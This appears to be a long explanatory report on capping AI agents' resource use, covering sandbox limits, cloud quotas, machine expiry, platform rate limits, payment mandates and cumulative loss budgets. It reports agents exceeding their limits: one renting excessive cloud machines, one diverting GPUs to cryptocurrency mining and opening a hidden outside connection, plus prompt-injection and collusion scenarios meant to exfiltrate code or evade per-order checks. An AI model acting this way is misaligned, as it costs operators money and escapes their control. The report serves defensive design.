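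The processor setting holds two numbers, an allowance and a period, both in microseconds. An allowance of 200,000 in every period of 100,000 gives the group the equivalent of two full processors. This is a rate limit, so a heavy program takes longer but still finishes, and it could use 16 processor-hours over an eight-hour session.

Waiting doesn't free memory in the same way. Above the soft limit, the kernel slows the group down but never kills anything, and in extreme conditions memory use can keep growing. Heo recommends the soft limit where an outside program monitors the group and can grant more memory or end the job. At the hard limit, the kernel kills a process. It might kill the database that the agent's tests depend on and leave the tests running, so a further setting makes it kill the whole group. The agent then sees only a failed command and may run it again. Qoder suggests reminding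 the agent in its instructions to be careful with resources, as an advisory budget alongside the hard one.

The process limit protects against fork bombs, which are programs that keep starting copies of themselves. Each copy can be tiny, so a fork bomb is likely to use up the machine's process IDs before it reaches a memory limit. With a limit of 256, the kernel refuses to start a 257th process, and the existing ones keep running.

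Groups can contain other groups, and the outer group's limits also apply to everything inside it. An operator can therefore give five sub-agents 4 GB each inside an outer group of 8 GB. The inner limits add up to 20 GB, which a budget split in advance wouldn't allow, but the kernel also caps the sub-agents' combined use at 8 GB. This works only if the agent can't write to the files that hold its own limits. Every limit in the table defaults to "max", which means no limit, so a sandbox has only the limits that someone has set.

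The settings in the table don't cap running time, disk space or network traffic. To limit running time, a program outside the group tracks the time and writes a 1 to the group's cgroup.kill file when the limit is reached. The kernel then ends every process in the group, including any that start while it is doing so. A similar file freezes the group so a person can examine it before deciding whether to end it. Limiting disk space requires a storage area of fixed size, because a cap on write speed only delays the disk filling up. At 100 MB a second, a program fills 25 GB in just over four minutes.

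Controlling network access requires a firewall or a proxy, and providers have opposite defaults. Anthropic's container for running code has no internet access, so the agent can't download a missing software package. E2B's sandboxes can reach the open internet unless the operator restricts them. E2B recommends restricting access for agents that handle secrets or read untrusted text.

### Quotas on an account

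Sandbox limits don't apply to machines the agent rents from a cloud provider, because those machines run outside the sandbox. The provider's quota on the account limits them instead. AWS measures its quotas for ordinary rented machines in virtual processors and sets them separately for each region and broad family of machine, so GPU machines have their own quota. New accounts often start with little or no GPU quota and have to ask for more.

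AWS also sets quotas on AgentCore Runtime, its service for hosting agents. An account can have 5,000 active sessions in each of two US regions and 2,500 in each other region, and customers can request more. If a faulty agent opened a new session every minute and each stayed active for eight hours, the default maximum lifetime of the underlying machine, the number of active sessions would level off at 480. That is less than a tenth of the quota in either US region, so the quota would never stop the agent. Because the quotas apply per region, an agent with access to both of those US regions and three others could have 17,500 active sessions.

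AWS says it sets these quotas to keep its services stable and available for all users. Low starting quotas also protect new customers from huge accidental bills. Neither purpose depends on how many machines a particular agent needs, and the protection from accidental bills weakens as the customer grows. If a company has its GPU quota raised for a training project in March, an agent that gets access to the account in October is subject to the higher quota. Operators set their own caps on an agent's iterations, running time and tokens, and AWS's quota page refers them elsewhere for these.

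### Machines that keep running

A rented machine keeps costing money until someone shuts it down, even if the agent that started it no longer exists, whereas a model call costs nothing more once it finishes.

Suppose a team asks an agent at 8 p.m. on Friday to test how fast a program runs on GPUs. The agent starts eight machines, runs the test for ten minutes, reports the result and stops. It has spent $2 on tokens, within its $5 cap, but the machines are still running when the team returns at 8 a.m. on Monday, 60 hours later.

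The bill depends on the price of the machines, which varies widely by chip for GPUs. The table uses $5 an hour for a modest machine and $44 for an expensive one. The $44 figure is an older AWS price for a large-memory server, taken from the FinOps Foundation's *Anomaly Detection at Multi-Million Dollar Cloud Spend Scale*.

| When the eight machines stop | Machine-hours | Cost at $5 an hour | Cost at $44 an hour |
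|---|---|---|---|
| After the ten-minute test | 1.3 | $7 | $59 |
| After 2 hours | 16 | $80 | $704 |
| On Monday morning | 480 | $2,400 | $21,120 |
| After 14 days | 2,688 | $13,440 | $118,272 |

Leaving the machines running over the weekend costs 360 times as much as the test. A lower token cap would have made no difference, and one that stopped the agent mid-task could make things worse, because the agent might have been about to shut the machines down.

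People also forget to shut down machines. The $44 price comes from a case in which engineers at a pharmaceutical company started three such servers in Sydney, at a combined cost of over $3,000 a day. The company's cloud bill was more than $3.5 million a month, so even a full month of the three servers would have added less than 3%, which an alert on the total bill could easily miss.

An expiry time limits the loss even if nobody notices it. By default, AgentCore Runtime ends a session's machine after 15 minutes without activity, and in any case after eight hours, according to AWS. The session can continue on a new machine, so the eight-hour limit applies to each machine, not to the whole job. A session in AWS's sandbox for running an agent's code ends after 15 minutes by default and can last at most eight hours, and its files are deleted when it ends (AWS's *Session management*).

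Limits on session length and idle time are getting longer. In August 2026, AWS introduced runtime instances for Bedrock agents that work for days or need GPUs, with sessions of up to 14 days (Tarre, 2026, *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*). Their idle timeout can also be set as high as 14 days (AWS, *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*). AWS charges its standard machine rates plus a fee for these instances, but bills default sessions only for the processor time and peak memory they use (InfoQ, 2026). A forgotten instance therefore costs more per hour than a forgotten default session, and it can run 42 times as long.

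Both expiry dates cover only machines that belong to a session. If the agent uses a credential to create a server, a database or a load balancer (which spreads traffic over several servers) in the customer's account, that resource has no expiry date unless the operator adds one. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* warns that the Elastic Beanstalk service automatically restarts whatever a customer stops, and that load balancers are designed to keep a minimum number of servers running, so the customer has to remove the managing service before the servers. The agent can also leave behind disks and network addresses in several regions, and AWS offers a tool that lists resources across all regions.

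An AWS budget action can target specific existing machines, but a list drawn up in advance won't include any that an agent creates later, so the action may leave those running.

### Unplanned machines and unplanned mining

The best-documented case of an agent renting far more computing capacity than it needed took place in May 2026 on DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. An operator told an agent to scan the network and gave it full access to an AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating another copy of everything each time. The operator found out a day later, when a $6,531.30 charge appeared on their card. AWS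 later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

If the charges built up over 24 hours, they averaged about $272 an hour. That would be $54 an hour for each of the original five machines, more than the pharmaceutical company paid for far larger ones, so most of the bill probably came from the duplicates, the other services or network traffic.

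*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the network's discussions first-hand, since Lan Tian took part in them. Lan Tian did not run the AWS account, so the post's information about it is second-hand. One member of the network suspected a scam when the agent first appeared, partly because its message mentioned a deadline. The post also has sections on misleading the agent and wasting its network traffic, so other people may have added to the cost.

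The agent said the deadline existed because its AWS key would expire the following week. An expired key can't create more machines, but those it has already created keep running. InfoQ found no limit on what the key could create or spend. The account's quotas evidently allowed at least 240 virtual processors, which shows that a default quota has little to do with what a task needs.

In the Alibaba case, an agent used machines it already had access to for an unintended purpose. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the team that built an agent model called ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about the team's training servers. The traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected a break-in or a badly configured firewall, but the alerts kept recurring, and the training logs showed that they coincided with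 episodes in which the agent was running code. Although no prompt had asked for it, the agent had diverted GPUs to mining and, in one instance, had opened a hidden connection from a server to an outside address, through which someone could have controlled the server remotely.

The team had reason to think limits were in place, because ROCK, the system that ran the sandboxes, could restrict each sandbox's network access, and the report also lists "resource guardrails" among its features. The report doesn't say how strict either was during these runs, but whatever network policy applied did not prevent the outside connection. The account of the incident also doesn't say how much GPU time the mining took or what it cost.

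A GPU quota would not have prevented the mining, because the agent didn't need more GPUs than the team had already allotted. Quotas limit how much computing an agent uses, but not what it uses it for. A list of permitted outside addresses would probably have been more effective, since a miner normally has to communicate with other computers to earn anything. The team's described remedy is to add training data in which the agent behaves safely, which relies on the model's trained behavior rather than an external limit.

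The report's main claim is credible, because a company has little to gain from announcing that its agent mined cryptocurrency. But it includes no transcript of the episodes, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent set out to mine or ran a downloaded program with a miner hidden inside it. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but a network restriction would help whether or not the mining was deliberate.

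### A quota for an agent

An operator choosing quotas for an agent starts with the task. For the DN42 scan, an operator could have allowed one region, two machines at a time, four virtual processors in total and no load balancers. AWS would have refused to launch the agent's first 48-processor machine, and the agent would have had to find a smaller design or ask its operator for a higher quota.

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive machine types for any account that an agent uses. This simple measure would have stopped the DN42 agent's plan, but the operator also has to limit the number of machines, because an agent restricted to small ones can still start hundreds. InfoQ suggests giving each agent workload its own account, so that tight limits don't obstruct the rest of the company and a quota raised for another project doesn't apply to the agent.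 The agent's credential shouldn't include permission to request a higher quota.

With an expiry date on both the credential and the machines, an operator can calculate the worst case in advance. Let M be the most machines the agent can have at once, p the highest hourly price of a permitted machine, K the number of hours its credential works, and L the number of hours each machine may live. The machines can cost at most

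M × p × (K + L)

because the agent could keep M machines running until its credential expires and start the last ones just before then. In the weekend example, with eight machines at $44, a credential that lasts one hour and a two-hour lifetime, the maximum is $1,056. Without a lifetime, L is however long it takes someone to notice. The formula leaves out disks, network traffic and other services, which need limits of their own.

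Something other than the agent has to enforce the lifetime of the machines it creates, because an agent that crashes or runs out of budget can't clean up. The operator can configure the account to reject machines without an expiry label, and run a scheduled program, with its own credential, that deletes expired resources in every region the agent can use. The program has to delete load balancers and other managing services first, or they may replace the servers it removes.

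Alerts can help if they are triggered by a machine's launch instead of its cost. AWS's activity log records a launch within minutes, long before the charge reaches the billing data. In the weekend example, an alert could have reached the team before 8:30 p.m. on Friday, but it would have helped only if someone read it that evening. A two-hour limit on the machine's lifetime would have ended the charges at 10 p.m. even if no one read the alert.

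Expiry dates can also destroy useful work. With a two-hour lifetime, a six-hour training run would lose everything it hadn't saved elsewhere. The operator can set a longer lifetime for such jobs, or let a person extend it. If the agent could extend the lifetime itself, a faulty agent could keep its machines running indefinitely.

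## Limits set by the platforms agents act on

An agent that sends email, publishes code, posts on social media or buys things does so through accounts on other companies' systems. Those companies limit what every account can do. Their limits apply even if the agent's operator has set none, and they cover messages, posts and payments, which a token budget doesn't.

### Email, code and posts

Google lets a user of its paid business service, Google Workspace, send up to 2,000 Gmail messages in any 24 hours, to at most 2,000 different addresses outside the company. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, a program acting for a signed-in user can make 5,000 requests an hour, with a lower limit on requests that create content, such as comments. X sets separate daily limits for posts, replies and private messages.

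| Action | Limit on one account | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail messages (paid Workspace) | 2,000 in 24 hours | no sending for up to 24 hours |
| GitHub requests | 5,000 an hour | requests fail until the hour resets |
| New content on GitHub | generally 80 a minute and 500 an hour | requests fail, and the program should wait at least a minute |
| Public posts on X (unverified) | 50 posts and 200 replies a day | an error until the period has passed |
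| Private messages on X | 500 a day | an error until the period has passed |

An operator can use these figures to work out the worst an uncapped agent could do. Suppose an agent with a Gmail account goes wrong at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checks until 8 a.m. on Monday. It could email 2,000 outside addresses immediately, another 2,000 after 24 hours and again after 48, reaching 6,000 in total. This would take only 12 messages, because each can go to 500 outside addresses. Over the same 62 hours, an agent on GitHub could post 31,000 comments. If each were 100 tokens long, the output would cost $62 at the Opus 5.5 price.

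An agent often shares an account with a person, so its activity can restrict what that person can do. If a GitHub app with a 15,000-request limit makes 10,000 requests for a user, it also uses up the 5,000 available to that user's own access keys. A user whose agent reaches the Gmail limit can't send new mail for up to 24 hours. If an agent keeps sending requests while over a limit, GitHub may ban it and Google may suspend the account. Google may also permanently restrict accounts that send spam.

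### How well these limits hold

The platforms enforce these limits on their own servers, so neither the agent nor its operator can edit them. A second key, like the one Improvado's agent found, doesn't raise the limit if it belongs to the same account. X counts actions through its website, app and API together, and GitHub does the same for new content, so an agent can't avoid either limit by switching to a browser.

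As with AWS's quotas, however, platforms set these limits for their own purposes. Google limits email to keep its systems healthy and accounts safe, GitHub wants to prevent abuse and keep its service available, and X cites strain on its systems. These limits have to leave room for busy legitimate customers, so an agent that sends 20 invoices a day could email 2,000 strangers in a day without exceeding Google's limit.

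Most of the limits also apply to each account separately, so a company that gives ten agents a mailbox each lets them email a combined 20,000 outside addresses a day. A platform can restrict such totals by also counting what each app does. X limits an app to 10,000 posts in 24 hours, according to OpenTweet, which sells software for scheduling posts. An app would reach that limit if 200 unverified accounts each used it to publish their full 50 original posts.

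Limits on the number of actions don't reflect what those actions do. If an agent sends the payroll to the wrong 400 people, Gmail counts one message. GitHub's limits on creating content don't cover deletions, so only its general request limits apply. GitHub counts most requests that change or delete something as five points and allows 900 points a minute, which permits 180 deletions a minute. A single deletion can remove a whole project if the agent's key allows it.

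A limit may also rise without anyone deciding that the agent needs more. Google allows trial accounts 500 messages a day and raises the limit automatically after the customer switches to a paid plan and pays $100, though the increase can take up to 75 days. Apps that belong to GitHub's Enterprise Cloud customers get 15,000 requests an hour. X's limit of 50 posts covers only unverified accounts. Its help page still mentions 2,400 updates a day, the published limit until May 2026 according to Roboin Blog's *Can you only post 50 times a day on X?* (2026), and that figure may still apply to verified accounts.

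### A limit introduced because of agents

On 17 June 2026, GitHub began letting open-source projects limit how many pull requests, or proposed code changes, an outside contributor can have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). A contributor at the limit has to close or merge one before opening another. Drafts don't count toward the limit, and projects can exempt people they trust.

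The notice gives the growing volume and low quality of contributions as the reasons and doesn't mention AI. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* links the limits to AI more clearly. Pull requests that an AI agent opens count towards its user's limit, and GitHub argues that pull requests have never been easier to open but still take a person about as long to review. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge over 90 million a month. These figures count only accepted contributions, so they don't show how many poor ones arrive or how many come from agents. But a GitHub product manager named "AI Slop at Scale" as the problem, according to CodeRabbit's *GitHub gives maintainers a throttle for the AI pull request*.

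Some projects had already taken stronger measures. heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* reports that curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports after receiving too many AI-generated ones. Another project, Ghostty, now accepts pull requests only by invitation.

An agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, so twenty agents working for one person share one allowance in each project. But if 200 projects each set a limit of three, those agents could still have 600 pull requests open. GitHub acknowledges that the limit doesn't stop someone from targeting hundreds of projects at once, and says it is exploring controls for that. The limit also doesn't cap the total over time, since an agent could keep closing pull requests and opening new ones.

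X says it cut its limit to 50 posts a day because of the load on its systems. PiunikaWeb's *Can't post on X?* (2026) initially linked users' error messages to an effort to curb automation, but that was the outlet's guess.

### Limits on a payment card

Payment limits can fit a task better than limits on emails or posts, because they are set in money and the account holder can choose the amount. When someone pays by card, the merchant uses a network such as Visa or Mastercard to ask the card's issuer to approve the payment. A rule applied at this point can stop a purchase before any money moves.

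Visa's *Getting Started* describes commercial card controls that cover spending, merchant type, location, sales channel and business hours. Visa also publishes a list of individual rules, including one that blocks online purchases above a chosen amount and another that blocks every country except those the customer selects.

An operator whose agent buys train tickets could give it a card that works only with railway companies, during office hours and for at most $200 a payment. If the agent tried to rent a server at night, the issuer would decline the payment. But the agent could still buy a $150 ticket to the wrong city, because these rules don't check whether the purchase is correct.

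In 2025 Visa and Mastercard launched programmes for purchases by agents. Both give the agent a payment token, which stands in for the card number. Visa requires companies that provide agents to register, and normally requires the cardholder to set up a passkey, a login tied to their device, before the agent can create a purchase instruction. Cardholders can add a spending limit, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers*. Visa receives information about each transaction in real time, so it can enforce these controls itself, according to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card*.

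Mastercard's version, Agent Pay, also applies limits set by the cardholder, and it links each transaction to a specific agent, according to Mastercard's *Agentic commerce momentum*. Banks can approve or block individual agents, the Miami Herald reports. A bank could therefore block a faulty agent without cancelling the customer's card.

### Signed mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The protocol uses mandates, signed digital documents that state what an agent may buy. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase made while the user is away involves five steps:

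1. The agent drafts limits for the purchase. An ordinary program, not a language model, shows them to the user, who signs them as an open mandate. It contains the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it.
2. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs the details.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact order.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet provider, checks the closed mandate against the limits in the open one. The card network does the same if one is involved. If the order passes, the wallet provider releases a payment credential.
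5. The merchant checks a matching mandate for the goods, and its payment processor checks that the credential is valid for this order.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code for all these checks, even at companies that use a language model elsewhere in the process.

The limits can cover the size of one payment, the total, the frequency, the permitted sellers and the dates, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*. For a total budget, the wallet provider or network approves a payment only if

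requested amount + sum of earlier payments ≤ budget

Suppose a user allows one payment a month for up to a year, with a maximum of $100.50 each and $1,000 overall. Nine payments at the maximum total $904.50, so a tenth of that size would exceed the budget even though the schedule allows twelve.

The specification is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but one example gives 100.50 and another gives 20000. A program that read 20000 as dollars would allow a payment of $20,000 instead of $200. Unless companies that exchange mandates agree on the unit, a correctly signed limit could be a hundred times too high.

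The budget also depends on an accurate record of earlier payments. To stop an agent from using one approval for several orders, AP2 bars it from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. A faulty or manipulated agent could ignore that rule, so the wallet provider needs its own record of which mandates the agent has used. AP2 doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent, so it is unclear how a budget would work when one agent delegates to several.

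Spending limits in AP2 have become easier to enforce since version 0.1, which listed a purchase over the user's budget as a possible dispute, with the signed mandate as evidence. Under version 0.2, the wallet provider can refuse such a purchase before paying.

### Who bears the loss

An agent can make an expensive mistake without exceeding its spending limit. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys 500 apples instead of five. At 50 cents each, the order would cost $250 and stay within a $300 limit.

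A user may have to pay for an agent's order even if it exceeded their instructions. For electronic payments from a bank account, US law limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 if they report the problem within two days, or $500 if they report it within 60. But these caps may not apply if the consumer gave their card or account details to another person who then exceeded their instructions. Credit cards have a separate $50 cap, which doesn't apply if the purchaser had authority to use the card. A banking association considers it unclear how either rule applies to AI agents. The card networks voluntarily promise cardholders no liability for unauthorised payments, but an issuer could argue that the user authorised the agent's order.

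*Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by Suresh, describes a similar gap from the merchant's side. Suresh works for the payment processor Worldpay, which sells fraud controls to merchants. If the agent has properly identified itself and the card credential is valid, the issuer generally bears fraud losses. But the card networks have no settled rule for an agent that misunderstands its instructions. American Express promised in April 2026 to protect cardholders whose registered agents make purchases, but this doesn't settle what the merchant might lose. A signed mandate can show what the user approved, but AP2 leaves each payment network to decide who pays.

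The user's protection also depends on how the agent pays. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may use newer payment systems, such as those based on digital currencies, which may offer fewer protections. A card limit doesn't cover these payments, so an agent's cryptocurrency wallet needs its own limit.

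## Per-action limits and cumulative limits

A card that declines any payment above $200 still lets an agent make a hundred payments of $199. A per-action limit checks one action against a ceiling, whereas a cumulative limit checks the running total. If each action may cost up to m and an agent takes n of them, the total can reach

n × m

and a per-action limit puts no bound on n.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 on one order of office supplies and $250 in a day. It places three $90 orders, each of which passes the $100 check, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. A more accurate check on each order wouldn't help, because the total depends on all three, so the company needs a separate check that adds up the day's spending.

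Per-action limits do less to control total exposure when many agents act at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a hypothetical company with fifty purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company accepts at most $250,000 at risk over a trading day. If a supplier's price jumps and every agent places one maximum order before it rises further, the company has committed $2.5 million, even though every order passed its check.

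### How small actions add up

Small actions can together exceed a cumulative limit because a larger action was deliberately split, because ordinary work is done in small steps, or because many agents react to the same event.

Splitting a payment keeps each part below the amount that would trigger a check. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested their company's fraud detectors on simulated payments by agents. When tuned to flag at most 10% of honest sessions, the detectors caught 53% of the 30 sessions with split payments, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Having people review every payment to catch the rest would be too expensive. In data from live agents, the median payment was $0.007, while one human review cost about a dollar, or 143 times as much.

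An agent's ordinary work can add up to a large change even when the agent isn't trying to avoid a check. A coding agent may make hundreds of small edits, none of which seems to need a security review. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a rule that counts the lines changed since the last passing security scan. Once the total exceeds 1,000, the rule blocks further edits until the agent runs a scan and the code passes.

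When many agents react to one event, as in the price example, each may be making a sensible decision, but they can also all make the same mistake. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) warns that updating a shared model could change the behaviour of every agent built on it at once, and recommends monitoring a total across all of them.

A cumulative limit works the same way in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on why the agents acted.

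### The precedent of bank deposits

US banks must report cash deposits or withdrawals of more than $10,000 in a day to the government. (The Treasury is working on raising that threshold, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.) Some customers avoid the report by keeping each deposit below the threshold, which the law calls structuring.

Under the federal regulation *Aggregation* (eCFR), a bank treats several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count. If a bank knows that a customer deposited $4,000 in cash at each of three branches on a Tuesday, it must report the deposits, whatever the customer's reasons.

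That rule misses deposits on different days or at different banks, so the law also makes structuring a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender also broke another law or took part in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The offence covers any amount, over any number of days and banks, but only if the purpose was to avoid the report. Guidance from the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN (2025), issued with the banking regulators, explains that deposits near $10,000 don't by themselves oblige a bank to report suspicious activity. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the $10,000 report.

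Lowering a threshold doesn't stop people from keeping transactions just below it. In September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order that makes currency exchanges, check cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico report cash transactions from $1,000. The order also encourages them to report transactions that appear to be deliberately kept below $1,000, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). An operator who cuts an agent's per-payment limit from $200 to $50 should likewise expect more payments just under $50.

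The rule of adding transactions together works well for agents, because a program can keep a total. The criminal offence is a poor fit because it depends on purpose, and an operator usually can't establish why an agent made four small payments instead of one. The bank's threshold works as an alert, since the bank still accepts the money, but an agent's operator can refuse a payment above the limit.

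### Charging for the loss that remains

Mohammadi's budget is a cumulative limit on losses. Each action reduces the budget by the loss that would remain after the company had used every refund, cancellation and other means of recovery. A cancelled draft order might not reduce it at all, while a signed long-term contract might reduce it by nearly the contract's full value.

For a purchase of value v, of which the company can recover a fraction r, the loss is

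v × (1 − r)

Nobody knows r in advance, so the budget charges each order the 95th percentile of its loss, which the actual loss should exceed only one time in twenty. In the paper's simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so the expected loss on a $50,000 order is $12,500. The 95th percentile is 52% of the order's value, so the budget charges $26,000. A $250,000 budget allows nine such orders, whereas a cap on the orders' full value would allow five. Without a shared limit, fifty maximum-size orders would lose $625,000 on average, 2.5 times the tolerance.

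The runtime, the software that carries out the agents' actions, applies the budget before each action:

1. A pricing service outside the model works out the charge from the type of action and its value.
2. The runtime looks up three balances: the agent's, its workflow's (the job it belongs to) and the tenant's (the organisation that owns all the agents).
3. If the charge would take any of the three over its budget, the runtime refuses the action.
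4. Otherwise it reserves the charge on all three in one indivisible step.
5. It makes the charge permanent when the action goes through, or returns it if someone cancels the action.

This applies the reserve-and-settle method for token spending to losses. If an agent has $30,000 left and its workflow has $40,000, but the organisation has only $20,000, the runtime refuses a $26,000 charge.

The agent can't choose how the runtime classifies its action. The runtime identifies the type from the tool and the service the tool calls, and charges an unrecognised action at the rate of the most expensive type it could be. Splitting an order doesn't reduce the charge either, so ten orders of $5,000 are charged the same $26,000 in total as one order of $50,000.

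### What the simulation found

Mohammadi simulated the purchasing company 300 times for each version of the controls. Ordinary purchases, typically of about $15,000, used roughly 85% of the budget over a run of 1,000 time steps. During a 50-step price alert, each agent was 100 times as likely as usual to propose a purchase.

| Control | Number of agents | Average loss, as a multiple of the tolerance |
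|---|---|---|
| Limit on each order, plus a rate limit for each agent | 50 | 2.4 |
| The same | 200 | 9.7 |
| The same | 1,000 | 48 |
| Shared budget | 10 to 1,000 | about 0.48 |
| Breaker that sees losses at once | 50 | 1.03 |
| Breaker that sees losses 50 steps late | 50 | 2.2 |

With fifty agents, the per-order checks approved every purchase and the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, but it never did so with the shared budget. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance even without a shared budget, so a small company could use per-action limits for years and discover the problem only after adding agents.

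The breaker halts all purchases once recorded losses reach the tolerance. When its information was 50 steps old, it reacted only after the price alert had ended and did little better than the per-order checks. An alert on a cloud bill fails in the same way.

The paper also simulated an attack in which colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in pieces below the per-order limit. The per-order checks let all of it through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces, and $200,000 when each agent was limited to 5% of the budget.

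These protections also prevented some useful purchases. The budget let through only 14% of the purchases proposed during the price alert, even though buying early may have been the right decision. Ordinary purchases afterwards had to wait for the budget to refill. When a person could approve up to 50 extra purchases per period, 93% of these later purchases went ahead, but this added $75,000 in recorded risk. Doubling the budget instead let more purchases through, but the company exceeded its tolerance in up to a third of runs.

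### Why pricing is the weak point

The study is a simulation in which the researchers set both the losses and the charges. The perfect record shows that the ledger adds correctly and that its charges were high enough to cover the simulated losses. A real company would have to estimate its losses, and the paper's other tests show what happens when those estimates are wrong.

When charges were half the correct amount, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs, and the ledger did not show this. Charges four times too high blocked 95% of the proposed value. Overcharging is the safer error because somebody notices when purchases stop. Misclassification did more damage. When colluding agents got final transfers recorded as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs.

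A budget works least well when the same event triggers purchases and makes them harder to undo. If fifty agents order from one supplier during a shortage and the company then tries to cancel, the supplier may refuse. Mohammadi modelled this by cutting average recovery from 75% to 25%. A $50,000 order then lost $37,500 on average, but the budget was still charged only $26,000 for it, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges as soon as the rush began solved the problem. Raising them five steps late left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and raising them ten steps late was no better than not raising them at all.

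Mohammadi's analysis of 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks offers some evidence that real agents act alike. One of the benchmarks, AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in the material that agents read. On average, 84% of the runs that met the same planted instruction took the same outside action, even though the agents were working on different tasks. This is good evidence that one piece of text can lead many agents to act the same way, but it doesn't show how often a company's purchasing agents would all rush to buy, because the benchmarks test agents separately and in artificial settings.

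### Charging for access by the minute

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* puts a budget on access instead of losses. An agent starts with few permissions, and each extra permission uses up budget for as long as the agent holds it. The paper suggests base rates of 1 unit a minute for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer.

A multiplier raises these prices as the session approaches a forbidden combination. In the paper's main case, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something outside. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third at any price. Reading a private file has the same base price as reading a public one, so its sensitivity affects the price only through the multiplier.

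The paper describes an attack on a coding agent with a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute. A message in a public project tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it, and the agent asks to read one more private project each minute. Each request uses more units than the last, so the agent doesn't have enough left for the ninth. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the system withdraws access to all eight projects. The ban on the forbidden combination, rather than the budget, stops the agent from publishing the code. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the design with real agents.

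Like Mohammadi's budget, this design makes splitting pointless, because the charge depends on everything the agent holds and rises with repeated requests. But minutes are a poor measure of harm when an agent can copy a project in seconds. Holding one private project for a minute uses about 3 of the 600 units, and by then the agent may have read all of it. The paper acknowledges this and recommends either a ban or approval for each use where misuse can't be undone. A charge for expected loss would apply in full from the first second, but someone would have to estimate the loss from a leak.

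### What counts as one action

An agent limited to ten Gmail messages a day can still reach 5,000 people, because each message can go to 500 addresses. An operator can avoid most such problems by counting each action's effects, such as the number of recipients, dollars or deleted records.

An amount can also change after the check. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurer that sends any applicant with more than $250,000 in recent losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the application passes. A later document raises the total to $285,000, but the software doesn't repeat the check and quotes a price automatically. A purchasing agent could exceed its limit in the same way by adding items to an approved order. Repeating the check on the final amount, just before the company commits to it, prevents this.

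Srivastava and Paul point out that a duplicate payment from a retry can match a genuine second purchase in amount, seller and timing. Their benchmark tells them apart with an identifier for each intended purchase. A budget in dollars should count both, since the money has left the account either way. But under a limit of one order a day, a failed payment could use up the day's allowance unless the ledger links the retry to the original order.

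### Whose total it is

A company with fifty agents needs a company-wide limit as well as a limit for each agent. Splitting a $250,000 budget equally would give each agent $5,000, too little to cover the $7,800 charge for a typical $15,000 order.

If workflows share a single budget, one faulty workflow can use it up and block the rest. In Mohammadi's simulation, a workflow that shared its budget with a faulty one got 48% of its purchases through. Adding workflow budgets, set at 60% of the organisation's total, raised this to 89%.

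A cumulative limit also has to carry over when one agent hands work to another. In the library that Sikaroudi describes, if a parent agent has a limit on dollars or tokens, its child must have one too, so that a capped agent cannot start an uncapped one.

Any total depends on knowing who is acting. Kurady and colleagues note that if an agent has several accounts or names, the ledger will add up the wrong set of actions, even if its records are complete. Sessions are a poor basis for a total because each new session starts from zero. In Srivastava and Paul's production data, every payment carried an agent identifier, but only 0.47% carried a session identifier. Banks face the same difficulty, which is why the adding rule covers transactions "by or on behalf of any person" and the offence of structuring extends across banks.

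Actions that affect other people may need a cumulative limit for each recipient. If ten agents each send a customer one payment reminder, every agent is within its own limit, but the customer receives ten reminders.

### How long the window lasts

*Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month for cloud services. The monthly limit caps the month's loss at $25,000, but the agent could spend it all in the first minute with five payments. A limit over a shorter period slows spending but can still allow a large total, since an agent limited to $250 a day can spend $7,500 in 30 days.

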